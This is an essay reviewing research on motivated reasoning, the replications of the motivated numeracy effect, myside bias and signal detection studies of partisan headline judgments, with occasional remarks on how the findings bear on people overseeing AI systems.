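The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre accept the result for the sake of argument and ask whether it involves motivated reasoning at all. Kahan elsewhere describes motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight of a piece of evidence to suit one's group. The numerate liberal who distrusts her first impression and works out the rates makes no such adjustment. She does the same calculation she would do for the skin cream, and gets it right. Her politics gave her a reason to calculate but did not distort the calculation, so the mechanism involves, in their words, "motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning".

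Kahan and colleagues think the remaining cases, in which a numerate person stops early, need no special explanation, because a pleasant first impression doesn't prompt anyone to keep reasoning. But the skin cream problem doesn't threaten anyone either, and many numerate people still did the sum. Numeracy, as Kahan and colleagues measure it, includes a habit of checking first impressions, so something about the gun control problem must have interfered with that habit.

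Glüer-Pagin and Spectre can only speculate about why people might avoid the calculation on a political topic. They may be afraid of what it would show, but that would be declining to reason rather than reasoning in a biased way. When the data look agreeable at first glance, people have to do the calculation to discover any threat. The philosopher Neil Levy's suggestion that skilled people recognize the threat and then suppress their reasoning therefore can't explain the avoidance.

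They claim only that Kahan's own explanation of the result does not require motivated reasoning, and they do not claim to know what produced it. If that explanation might be correct, a numeracy effect is no extra evidence that motivated reasoning drives political disagreement over facts. They mention another possible explanation that does not involve people's wishes. Numerate people may also be better informed, or think they are, and so have more confidence in their existing beliefs when a table contradicts them.

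The objection is convincing for any single calculation, but less so for the pattern across many. Kunda's broader account of motivated reasoning includes the effect of wishes on which evidence a person consults. Someone who checks only the results she dislikes will correct the errors that hurt her side and keep the ones that help it. After many tables, her beliefs will have moved toward her side even if she never made an arithmetic mistake. It seems reasonable to call this motivated reasoning, even though her wish affects only when she stops checking.

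The two kinds of bias call for different remedies. If an overseer gives unwelcome evidence too little weight, more time with the evidence may just give him more opportunities to do so. If he stops reasoning too early, it would help to have a simple rule that he work out the failure rate in every report on the AI system, including those that look good at first glance. He would then have to put the same effort into every report, even if he remained just as partial.

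### Counting the replications

Researchers use the term "motivated numeracy" in two ways, which makes the evidence on whether skill widens the gap harder to interpret. Some use it for the claim that the gap grows with numeracy. Others use it more loosely for people's tendency to misread data that clash with their politics.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) write in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no increase in polarization among highly numerate people. They therefore failed to replicate it by the stricter definition, which requires that increase and is the relevant one for Motivated System 2 reasoning. They also list four earlier replication attempts as successes. Kahan and Peters themselves ran one with 1,596 participants, and Nurse and Grant gave 504 Australians a version about climate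 change. Washburn and Skitka covered several American controversies, and Khanna and Sood ran three studies on gun laws.

Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) counted differently, listing one successful independent replication (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results. The failures include the study by Connor and colleagues and work by Baker and colleagues (2020), who also examined the difficulty of the problem.

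The Australian result deserves some weight because a different team tested a different issue in a different country. But its sample was less than half the size of the original, and detecting an effect of numeracy on the size of a bias takes far more participants than detecting the bias itself.

Several of the failed replications were also weak tests. Connor and colleagues planned to recruit 1,600 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, but ran out of money after 746. The participants, most of them British, first spent some time researching their topic online. Half used a tool for finding counterarguments, which did not work properly for everyone. They all then saw data about the effect of a stricter immigration policy on radicalization. The research may have made them more careful than Kahan's participants, and there was no comparison group that skipped it.

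The largest replication, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, had 3,000 participants, nearly three times as many as the original. Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and analysis in advance, so that researchers cannot choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* that Persson and colleagues found no general tendency for the effect of politics to grow with numeracy, which was the original's main finding. Stagnaro and colleagues call the results mixed.

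Yu and Opfer gave the skin cream and gun control problems to 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, half of whom first saw the data as number lines instead of a table. They found no reliable evidence that numeracy amplified political bias. An effect did appear when they replaced participants' politics with their prior opinions on each question, but they had not planned this analysis, and the effect also appeared for the skin cream problem.

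In their sample, politics correlated only weakly (.24) with opinions on whether gun control increases crime, so many participants may have felt no conflict when the data went against their party. More numerate participants also did significantly worse than less numerate ones when the correct answer was that the cream had reduced rashes, even though skill with numbers should help on a neutral problem. It is hard to know what participants were doing in that version, which is a reason to be cautious about both the failure to replicate and the unplanned result about prior opinions.

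### The objection about samples

In 2017, Kahan and Peters answered the first reports of failed replications in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are greatly exaggerated*. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, they argued that a fair test needs a large sample that accurately represents typical Americans, and that small convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to recruit, may miss the effect.

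The objection has some merit, since an experiment about typical partisans needs a sample of them. Yu and Opfer's sample was 53 percent Democrats and only 21 percent Republicans, and the weak link between politics and opinions on guns suggests that those Republicans were unusual. They also answered about one more numeracy question correctly, on average, than Kahan's participants. But small samples cannot explain every failure to replicate, since Persson and colleagues had 3,000 participants.

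*Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a post on the website of Kahan's research project, the Cultural Cognition Project, raises a second issue. It discusses a conference paper by Ballarini and Sloman, who reported failing to replicate motivated numeracy while testing a way to reduce bias. The post recommends checking, among other things, whether any replication's result differs statistically from the original. This is a higher standard than failing to find an effect, because a small study may find nothing and still be compatible with the original result, in which case it shows very little.

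### The 2023 replication

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet the objection about samples. They used AmeriSpeak, a survey panel that recruits its members by random sampling from the US population instead of letting people sign themselves up. Before collecting data, they asked one of the original researchers whether the panel would be representative enough, and the researcher agreed that it would.

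The study took place in January 2022 and had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as the original. Stagnaro and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants gave their position on the issue and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read about a study comparing cities with and without a relevant policy, and saw a table with the same four numbers that Kahan and colleagues used. The correct answer again varied at random.

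People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer favoured their own side (95 percent interval 5.2 to 13.5 points). More numerate people also did better overall, as expected if the numeracy test measures something useful for the task.

Numeracy helped about equally whether the correct answer was congenial or uncongenial, with estimated effects on the chance of a correct answer of 0.111 and 0.110, respectively. The interaction, which measures how much the congenial advantage changes with numeracy, was 0.002, whereas motivated numeracy requires it to be clearly positive. The interaction was close to zero for both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

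On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the less numerate half of participants were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited them, while the more numerate half had an advantage of 2 points, not distinguishable from zero. This difference is in the opposite direction from Kahan's result and is what the lazy-reasoning account predicts, but it was not statistically significant, and there were only about 470 people per issue. Only the tax question produced a pattern like Kahan's, and it was not significant either.

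Some intervals in the published paper do not fit the estimates beside them. For example, the interval for the overall effect of numeracy runs from 0.035 to 0.077, which does not include the estimate of 0.111. The intervals and estimates may come from analyses that measured numeracy on different scales. The interval for the interaction runs from −0.04 to 0.0043, which is not centered on the estimate of 0.002, so the upper limit is probably a misprint for 0.043. These errors make the size of the numeracy effect uncertain, but they matter less for the main conclusion, because the effect was almost identical for congenial and uncongenial answers.

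The likely correction makes the two studies directly comparable. Kahan's highly numerate and less numerate groups were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in numeracy. If the interaction in the 2023 study is also per standard deviation, its upper limit of 0.043 means that the partisan gap could widen by up to about 8 points between two such groups. The original estimate was 20 points, with a lower limit of 4. An effect of 4 to 8 points would therefore be just about compatible with both studies, but the 20-point effect that Kahan and colleagues reported would not be compatible with the 2023 study, at least as an average over these five issues.

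The 2023 sample meets the objection that Kahan and Peters raised. It is arguably better than the original sample, because AmeriSpeak selects people at random, whereas Kahan and colleagues describe their participants only as a nationally diverse sample recruited by YouGov. Supporters of the original finding would have to appeal to other differences. The studies were almost nine years apart, and the political meaning of gun control may have changed in that time. The original asked about a ban on concealed handguns and crime, while Stagnaro and colleagues give the effect of gun control on gun deaths as an example of their questions. Their participants also took the numeracy test before seeing the table, which may have encouraged them to calculate. Any of these differences could matter, but Kahan's theory does not obviously predict that they would eliminate the effect.

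Neither account had predicted the overall pattern. Partisans were about equally biased whatever their numeracy, so numeracy neither reduced polarization, as the lazy-reasoning account predicts, nor increased it. In the model, b and c are positive and d is about zero. The positive c is the biggest change from the original experiment, in which numeracy seemed to give people almost no help with uncongenial data.

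It also affects how to respond to political disagreement over facts. Kahan and colleagues argued that we should not expect better science education to end such disputes, and that the remedy was to keep factual questions from becoming tests of loyalty. If the 2023 result is right, teaching people to read data would still leave a partisan gap, but people on both sides would be right more often, including about facts they dislike. The same would hold for an overseer who got better at reading data about his AI system.

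### Who ran the studies

Both sides of this dispute have run experiments that support their own position. Two of the original authors ran the larger of the clearly successful replications, which had 1,596 participants. On the team behind the 2023 study, Rand had co-written *Lazy, not biased*, and he and Tappin had argued in work with Pennycook that prior beliefs could explain findings like Kahan's. The team had reason to hope for the result they got, but they had preregistered their plan and agreed on the sample with one of the original authors, which left them less room to produce that result by choosing a favourable test.

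The other failures are also not all independent of one another, because Västfjäll and Tinghög co-authored four of the nine studies that Stagnaro and colleagues list as failed or mixed, including the one with 3,000 participants. But they have no obvious interest in refuting Kahan, and Västfjäll had earlier published research on numeracy with Peters and Slovic, two of Kahan's co-authors. Yu and Opfer had even predicted that numeracy would amplify political bias, but reported that it did not.

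## Myside bias and cognitive ability

In the 2023 replication by Stagnaro and colleagues, numerate people favoured their own side about as much as everyone else did. Psychologists who study intelligence had already found a similar result using arguments instead of tables. They were measuring myside bias, the tendency to judge or produce evidence and arguments in favour of one's own position. The position need not be political, and people show the bias about tuition fees, dangerous cars and their own answers to logic problems.

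### Measuring the bias

One way to measure myside bias is to count arguments. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), a review by the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, describes a task in which students read that a year of university really costs $12,000, of which students pay about $3,500 and taxpayers pay the rest. The students then write arguments for and against making students pay the full cost. A student who writes five arguments for her own position and two against it has a myside score of three.

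Someone who lists more arguments for her own side than against it may hold that position because she knew more arguments for it, so a lopsided list isn't proof of bad thinking. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the arguments themselves. Stanovich and West asked students to rate arguments about abortion that experts had judged about equally good, and the students gave higher ratings to the ones that supported their own opinion. In similar experiments by Klaczynski and colleagues, people criticized flawed studies more harshly when they disliked the conclusion.

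Another method is to give two groups mirror-image cases and compare their verdicts. Stanovich and West told one group that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the US Department of Transportation was considering a ban. In this group, 78.4 percent thought the United States should ban the car, and 73.7 percent thought it should not be allowed on American streets. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the car it actually described, and was told that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4 percent of this group thought Germany should ban the Explorer, and 39.2 percent thought it should not be allowed on German streets.

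The gaps of 27 and 34.5 points are large, but part of each could come from other differences between the two cases. The German car was not named, while the Explorer was a familiar model, and some people may hesitate to tell another country what to ban.

### Intelligence and the size of the bias

On all three measures, more intelligent people were about as biased as less intelligent people. In the car experiment, the gap was the same for people above and below median intelligence. More intelligent people wrote more arguments in total, but their lists were no more balanced. In Klaczynski's experiments, people with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both the studies they agreed with and those they disagreed with, but the difference in harshness between the two was the same as for people with less verbal ability. In the model from the start of this discussion, c is positive and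 d is about zero, as in the 2023 numeracy study.

Stanovich and West also looked at biases that come from people's own circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke, and people who drank more were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. They made eight such comparisons in two 2007 experiments with 1,484 university students and found very little evidence that the more able students were less biased. The 2013 review mentions 15 policy positions on which students showed myside bias, and the bias was not smaller in the more able group on any of them.

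This is good evidence that skill does not remove the bias, but not that skill enlarges it, so it does not support Motivated System 2 reasoning.

Most participants were university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, and this makes any correlation with intelligence look smaller. If the true correlation between intelligence and bias were −.20, and students' intelligence scores were two-thirds as spread out as the general population's, the correlation among students would be about −.13, which a small study could easily miss. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that several of the correlations were zero, not just low.

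In his Quillette essay *The Bias That Divides Us*, which shares its title with his 2021 book, Stanovich calls myside bias an "outlier bias" because almost every other bias he and West studied was weaker in more intelligent people. One example is belief bias in formal logic. More intelligent people are better at recognizing that the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, so cigarettes are good for the health" is valid even though its conclusion is false.

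The 2013 review attributes the difference to the instructions. In the logic task, researchers tell people to assume that the premises are true and ignore what they know. In the usual myside tasks, nobody tells them to set their opinions aside. Intelligence seems to help people suppress an opinion once they know they should, but it doesn't help them notice when they should.

If so, myside bias may be less unusual than the word "outlier" suggests. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many classic biases were also unrelated to cognitive ability. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article published by the British Psychological Society, adds that this happens when each participant sees only one version of a problem and so can't notice that she would have answered the other version differently. An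 overseer of an AI system is usually in the same position, because he sees what his own system did but not the same conduct by a competitor's system.

Myside bias also depends more on the belief than on the person. The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*, a web summary of this research, quotes Toplak and Stanovich's suggestion that beliefs differ in how strongly they "repel contradictory ideas". Someone who is fair about tuition fees may be very unfair about abortion. It would therefore be hard to choose an overseer who is unbiased in general, and more sensible to ask whether a candidate already has a strong opinion about the system in question. Toplak and Stanovich found less bias among students who had spent longer at university, but those students may have differed in other ways.

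### Political knowledge

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that the people who knew most about politics were often the most biased. They ran two studies at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 students. The students rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action, after being told repeatedly to be objective and set their feelings aside. They also took a 17-question test of political knowledge, which asked, for example, what proportion of Congress can override a presidential veto.

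The table shows how strongly students' existing attitudes affected their ratings. Zero means no effect, and one would mean that going from complete opposition to complete support moved the balance of ratings from one end of its scale to the other. The number of students is in parentheses.

| Study and issue | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, affirmative action | −0.23 (17) | 0.67 (24) |
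| Study 1, gun control | 0.69 (20) | 0.63 (19) |
| Study 2, affirmative action | 0.26 (20) | 0.51 (24) |
| Study 2, gun control | 0.10 (24) | 0.48 (22) |

The more knowledgeable students were significantly more biased on affirmative action in both studies. On gun control, the two groups were equally biased in Study 1, and the difference in Study 2 was only marginally significant. With about 20 students in each group, none of these estimates is precise.

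Taber and Lodge also found that knowledgeable students spent several seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with. When asked to list their thoughts in Study 2, students made more comments about those arguments, and nearly all of these comments were hostile. In another task, students could open 8 of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association. The most knowledgeable students chose sources on their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time, even though Taber and Lodge had asked them to search even-handedly.

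Attitudes moved further apart as a result, though not only among the knowledgeable. After participants rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes became about 27 percent more extreme among the most knowledgeable third and about 20 percent more extreme among the least knowledgeable third. The two groups differed clearly only on gun control, where the most knowledgeable became more extreme and the least knowledgeable did not.

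Knowledge and reasoning ability may well have different effects. Taber and Lodge suggest that knowledge gives people facts to use against arguments they dislike, whereas someone can score high on an intelligence test without knowing anything about gun control. People who know a lot about politics also tend to care about it, so a knowledge test may partly measure motivation. But Taber and Lodge did not measure reasoning ability, so their data cannot separate its effects from those of knowledge, and the studies of intelligence used different tasks.

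People who know more are not always more biased. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, students with more prior knowledge divided their attention more evenly between the two sides while reading, and afterwards produced more balanced arguments. Knowing about a scientific question may have a different effect from knowing about party politics. An overseer needs to understand how an AI system works, and this evidence gives little reason to fear that such knowledge would make them more biased, though years of arguing about the system in public might.

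### Reasoning as argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber offer an explanation of why intelligent people remain biased. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could persuade others and judge whether others' arguments should persuade them. Most psychologists assume instead that reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs.

People learn a great deal from one another, but a speaker may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners need to be careful. They can judge how far to trust the speaker and check whether a claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust enough can still convince them by starting from something they accept and showing that her conclusion follows from it. Both speaker and listeners benefit, because true information gets through more often.

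On this theory, speakers and listeners need different skills. A speaker needs arguments for her conclusion, so she looks for those rather than for objections. She doesn't need to look very hard, because if her first argument fails, the listener will tell her what is wrong and she can offer a better one. A listener has more to lose from a bad argument and should examine it more carefully. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy and biased when they produce arguments, and stricter when they judge other people's.

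The lazy-reasoning and motivated-reasoning accounts of reflection can be combined. The lazy-reasoning account is right that people don't examine their own first answers closely enough, but thinking for longer may not help people who spend the time producing more arguments for the same answer. They would do better to argue with someone who disagrees.

### Rejecting one's own arguments

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. In the first experiment, 237 Americans on Mechanical Turk solved five logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with another participant's answer and explanation and a reminder of their own answer, and could change their answer.

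On one problem, Trouche and colleagues gave participants a false reminder of their earlier answer. They told participants who had answered wrongly that they had chosen the correct answer, and told those who had answered correctly that they had chosen a common wrong one. They presented each participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's.

About half the participants later said they had noticed the switch, and Trouche and colleagues excluded them. Of the rest, 56 percent rejected their own argument. In a second experiment, with 174 participants, the figure was 58 percent. In both experiments, people were more likely to reject their own argument when it supported a wrong answer.

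| | Rejected own argument for a wrong answer | Rejected own argument for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 66% (42 of 64) | 41% (18 of 44) |
| Experiment 2 | 69% (34 of 49) | 43% (16 of 37) |

The second experiment also tested whether people improve when they reason alone. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Few did, and they changed correct answers (13 percent) about as often as wrong ones (17 percent). Producing an argument didn't help them find their mistakes. When they later judged the same arguments presented as someone else's, the proportion with the correct answer rose from 43 to 64 percent.

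The problems were about logic, so nobody had a political reason to prefer one answer. People were lenient toward an argument simply because it was theirs. An overseer might likewise defend his first verdict on an AI system even if he had nothing to gain from it.

However, about two in five participants who had been right rejected their own good argument and kept a wrong answer, apparently because they thought the wrong answer was theirs. The same bias toward their supposed answer helped participants who had been wrong, so the difference of about 25 points between the columns is better evidence of good judgment than the overall rejection rate.

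Excluding participants who noticed the switch is another weakness. In the first experiment, 64 percent of those who had answered correctly noticed it, compared with 41 percent of those who had not. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The study also lacked a comparison in which people saw the rival answer beside their own argument, correctly labelled as theirs, so some of the improvement could be due to seeing the correct answer singled out. No direct replication appears to have been published, and even a successful one would support only the difference between producing and judging arguments, not the claim about evolution.

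Disagreeing with an argument's conclusion seems to make people evaluate it more strictly than distrusting its source does. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. Trouche and colleagues note that people examine an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. An overseer who wants someone to check his reasoning should therefore choose a colleague who has reached a different verdict, because one who shares his verdict may be as lenient as he is.

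Exchanging arguments may work less well for politics than for logic. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. Taber and Lodge's students also judged other people's arguments, and they were strict mainly with the other side's. A logic problem has an answer that a good argument can demonstrate, but many disputes about gun control or an AI system's conduct do not.

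However, people can often argue the other side well when asked. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand (2025) had participants write reasons for and against their own position, which opponents then rated. Participants passed if opponents agreed with their arguments at least as much as with those of genuine supporters. Mutual understanding was high on all three topics. People may therefore give one-sided arguments more because they don't look for opposing reasons than because they can't find them.

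### Open-mindedness and humility

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to consider other opinions, look for evidence against one's own and put off a conclusion until the evidence is in. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that questionnaire scores for this disposition predict most kinds of good reasoning. People with high scores are less superstitious, for example, with correlations as strong as −.59. But they report that the scores do not predict the avoidance of myside bias, even though the disposition sounds like the opposite of that bias.

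The questionnaires may be part of the reason. A typical item asks people whether they should revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. Stanovich and Toplak point out that a person can agree while thinking of a belief she would happily give up, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter. Her answer is then a poor guide to how she would treat evidence against her vote.

Open-minded people are still better judges of arguments in general. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacies about subjects such as cannabis, immigration and nuclear power. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking found the fallacies less convincing (a correlation of −.38), as did those with higher CRT scores (−.29). These correlations measure accuracy, not how evenly people treated the two sides. Of the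 earlier studies on evenness that the paper reviews, some found less bias among analytic thinkers, some found more and some found no difference.

Research on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, is just as divided. PsyPost's *Greater intellectual humility is associated with less political myside bias* (2022) describes a study of 975 people in which the humbler participants were less biased. But *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025) reports three studies in which people with more humility and more actively open-minded thinking showed stronger myside bias. They also judged arguments for their own side more accurately.

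Han and colleagues presented their results as a conference poster, so the finding is preliminary. They suggest that thinking carefully about an issue beforehand can produce the bias. The measure may also explain part of the result. If most of the arguments for a person's own side were good, better judgment would lead her to rate them higher, which would widen the gap between her ratings of the two sides.

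## Separating the ability to tell true from false from the tendency to favour one's own side

A person's answers about a set of headlines depend on how well she can tell true ones from false ones and on how readily she answers "true". Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, estimates the two separately. Studies that apply it to headlines give some support to both accounts of reflection, because each account is mainly about a different one of the two.

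### Two curves and a threshold

Headlines can be placed along a horizontal line by how true they seem to a reader, with obviously false on the left and obviously true on the right. False headlines form a bell curve along this line, and true headlines form a second one, equally wide but further to the right. The curves overlap because some true headlines sound absurd and some false ones sound ordinary. The reader sets a threshold on the line and answers "true" to every headline to the right of it.

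Discrimination ability is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Response bias is the tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the headline, and it depends on where the reader puts the threshold. If she moves it to the left, she accepts more true headlines and more false ones, but the curves stay where they are. In symbols:

P(answer "true") = Φ(b + d·x)

Here x is +½ for a true headline and −½ for a false one, d is discrimination ability and b is response bias. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, so Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is about 84 percent. A reader with a positive b leans toward "true", and one with a negative b leans toward "false". (The letters b and d had different meanings in the earlier model of bias and skill.)

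Suppose two readers both have a discrimination ability of 1. The first has no response bias, so she accepts 69 percent of true headlines and 31 percent of false ones. The second is more suspicious, with a b of −0.5, and accepts 50 percent of true headlines and 16 percent of false ones. The second reader would look like the better judge in a study that counted only false headlines, because she rejects 84 percent of them, compared with 69 percent for the first.

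Average accuracy has the same problem. If four in five headlines are false, the suspicious reader is right 77 percent of the time and the other reader 69 percent. If four in five are true, the suspicious reader's accuracy falls to 57 percent and the other reader's stays at 69 percent, although neither reader's ability has changed. Using equal numbers of true and false headlines, as most studies do, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

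Mistaking greater caution for better judgement has practical consequences. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, give the example of police line-ups. Witnesses pick out innocent people less often when they see the people in a line-up one at a time rather than all together, and some researchers concluded that showing them one at a time was better. Later analyses found that it only made witnesses more cautious. Similarly, people sometimes reject more false headlines after a training exercise only because they have become more suspicious of all headlines. But training can also improve people's ability to tell true from false, as Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) found in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with games and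 videos that prepare people for misinformation.

### Lazy and biased at once

Pennycook and Rand asked whether people who believe false news are lazy or biased. Batailler and colleagues argue that they can be both. If reflection helps people check claims, those with higher CRT scores should be better at telling true headlines from false ones. If people favour their own side, they should be readier to answer "true" to headlines that suit their side than to headlines that don't. If System 2 reasoning is motivated, this difference should be larger among more reflective people. Each prediction could be right or wrong independently of the others.

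Batailler and colleagues tested all three predictions on the data from Pennycook and Rand's two studies, after converting the four-point accuracy ratings into "true" or "false". Participants with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, which supports the first prediction. Participants were also more willing to accept headlines that favoured their own side, and this was the larger of the two effects. But this partisan bias was about the same whatever a participant's CRT score (p = .61 for the two studies combined), so reflection neither strengthened nor weakened it.

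Whether a statement favoured people's own side affected their readiness to call it true much more than their ability to tell true from false, both here and in the Argentine study of politicians' statements. In the Argentine study, Perez Santangelo and Solovey estimated the effect on that ability at only 0.08.

In the reanalysis, each participant judged few headlines favouring each party, so estimates of one person's threshold are noisy. This makes it harder to detect a small relation between CRT score and partisan bias.

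### A meta-analysis of 31 studies

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about reflection and partisan bias from a much larger data set. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, they combined the raw data from 31 studies, in which 11,561 American Democrats and Republicans made 256,337 judgments of headlines. Participants were right 67.87 percent of the time. On average they leaned toward neither "true" nor "false", though those in some studies leaned clearly one way.

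Sultan and colleagues measured analytical thinking by CRT score. They rated congeniality on a seven-step scale, from headlines that strongly favoured the other party to headlines that strongly favoured the participant's own. They scaled both measures so that each coefficient compares a value one standard deviation above the mean with one a standard deviation below it. The table gives the estimates with their 95 percent intervals.

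| | Discrimination ability (d) | Response bias (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.19 (1.03 to 1.36) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Effect of analytical thinking | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| Effect of congeniality | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |
| Interaction of the two | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) |

More analytical participants were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, as the lazy-reasoning account predicts. Analytical thinking had the largest effect on this ability of any factor in the main analysis. Age had a smaller effect (0.38), and formal education had no credible effect. More analytical participants were also somewhat more inclined to answer "false" to any headline.

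Congeniality made people more willing to answer "true" but had no credible effect on discrimination. This partisan bias was stronger among more analytical participants (interaction = 0.16), as Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts. Congeniality shifted response bias by 0.21 (0.29 minus half of 0.16) for someone one standard deviation below the mean in analytical thinking, and by 0.37 for someone one standard deviation above.

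Eight of the 31 studies behind these results had no CRT scores. Sultan and colleagues used the average score for them, so those studies provide no information about analytical thinking. Sixteen lacked ratings of which party each headline favoured, so the team had GPT-4, a language model, rate all the headlines, after checking that it agreed with existing classifications 88 percent of the time. Random errors in these ratings would make the effects of congeniality look smaller than they are.

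### Four kinds of headline

The coefficients are easier to interpret as percentages. The percentages below come from putting Sultan and colleagues' estimates into the formula, and their paper does not report them. "More analytical" and "less analytical" refer to one standard deviation above and below the average for analytical thinking, and "congenial" and "uncongenial" refer to the same for congeniality.

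Take a more analytical reader and a true, uncongenial headline. On the scale Sultan and colleagues used, analytical thinking is +½ and congeniality is −½, so their product is −¼. Then:

d = 1.19 + 0.66/2 − 0.10/2 − 0.04/4 = 1.46

b = −0.03 − 0.19/2 − 0.29/2 − 0.16/4 = −0.31

The reader's chance of answering "true" is Φ(−0.31 + 0.73), or about 66 percent. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

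| Headline | Less analytical readers who answer "true" | More analytical readers who answer "true" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial and true | 73% | 80% | +7 |
| Congenial and false | 39% | 23% | −16 |
| Uncongenial and true | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| Uncongenial and false | 33% | 15% | −18 |

More analytical readers are much less likely to accept false headlines, including those that suit them, but hardly more likely to accept true headlines that don't suit them. This matches the raw correlations in Pennycook and Rand's studies, where CRT score was almost unrelated to belief in uncongenial true headlines in three of four groups. The two findings probably come from separate data, because Sultan and colleagues excluded participants who also had to say whether they would share the headlines, and Pennycook and Rand's participants had to do so.

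Analytical readers gain little on uncongenial truths because two effects offset most of their better discrimination. Better discrimination adds 0.32 to the number inside Φ, but general scepticism subtracts 0.19 and the interaction, which represents stronger partisan bias, subtracts another 0.08. Without the interaction, the gain would be about 5 points instead of 2, so scepticism toward all headlines reduces the gain more than the stronger partisan bias does. If the errors in these estimates are independent, the true change could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 6.

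The percentages describe a typical reader and a typical headline. Readers and headlines vary, which brings average accuracy closer to chance. The formula predicts about 72 percent accuracy for a reader of average analytical thinking, but the participants' average was about 68 percent.

Each account of reflection made one correct prediction. The lazy-reasoning account correctly predicted that reflective people would be less likely to believe congenial falsehoods. This relation would reverse only if the interaction were more than six times as large as estimated. Motivated System 2 reasoning correctly predicted that reflective people would be more polarized. For true headlines, the gap in belief between readers who find the headline congenial and those who find it uncongenial is 9 points among the less analytical and 14 among the more analytical. For false headlines, the gap grows from 6 points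 to 8.

If these results apply to AI oversight, a more analytical overseer would be much less likely to believe false reassurance about their AI system, but not much more likely to believe a correct report of misconduct.

He could partly make up for this by accepting bad news on weaker evidence. If the more analytical reader in the example held uncongenial headlines to the same standard as congenial ones, she would accept 79 percent of the true uncongenial headlines instead of 66 percent, but also 25 percent of the false ones instead of 15 percent. Her accuracy on uncongenial headlines would rise by only about a percentage point. The change would still be worthwhile for an overseer if investigating a false alarm does less harm than missing real misconduct, as is often the case.

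### How far to trust the interaction

Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the interaction because it is small. They also note that studies with large, representative samples have not found it, and that its small size doesn't explain why. They suspect that part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since researchers have used numeracy, education, intelligence and CRT scores as if they measured the same ability.

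Even the large studies may have been too small, however. The numeracy experiments measured how much more often people are right when the correct answer suits them. In the example, the correct answer suits readers when a headline is congenial and true or uncongenial and false. Less analytical readers are right about 8 points more often on those headlines than on the others, and more analytical readers about 11 points, so the advantage widens by less than 4 points. The null result in the 2023 probability sample still allowed for a widening of up to about 8 points between groups almost as far apart in numeracy. Headlines and tables of data are different tasks, but an effect this size could easily have gone undetected there. It is also much smaller than the effect Kahan and colleagues originally reported.

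More recent evidence does not confirm the interaction. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave 274 American partisans a seven-item CRT and 80 political headlines, 20 of each of the four kinds. In a second study, they asked 222 people, most of them British, about claims about COVID-19 vaccines. CRT score was clearly related to discrimination ability in both studies (r = .30 and .32). Its correlations with myside bias, measured as the difference in a person's threshold between congenial and uncongenial claims, were .11 and −.12.

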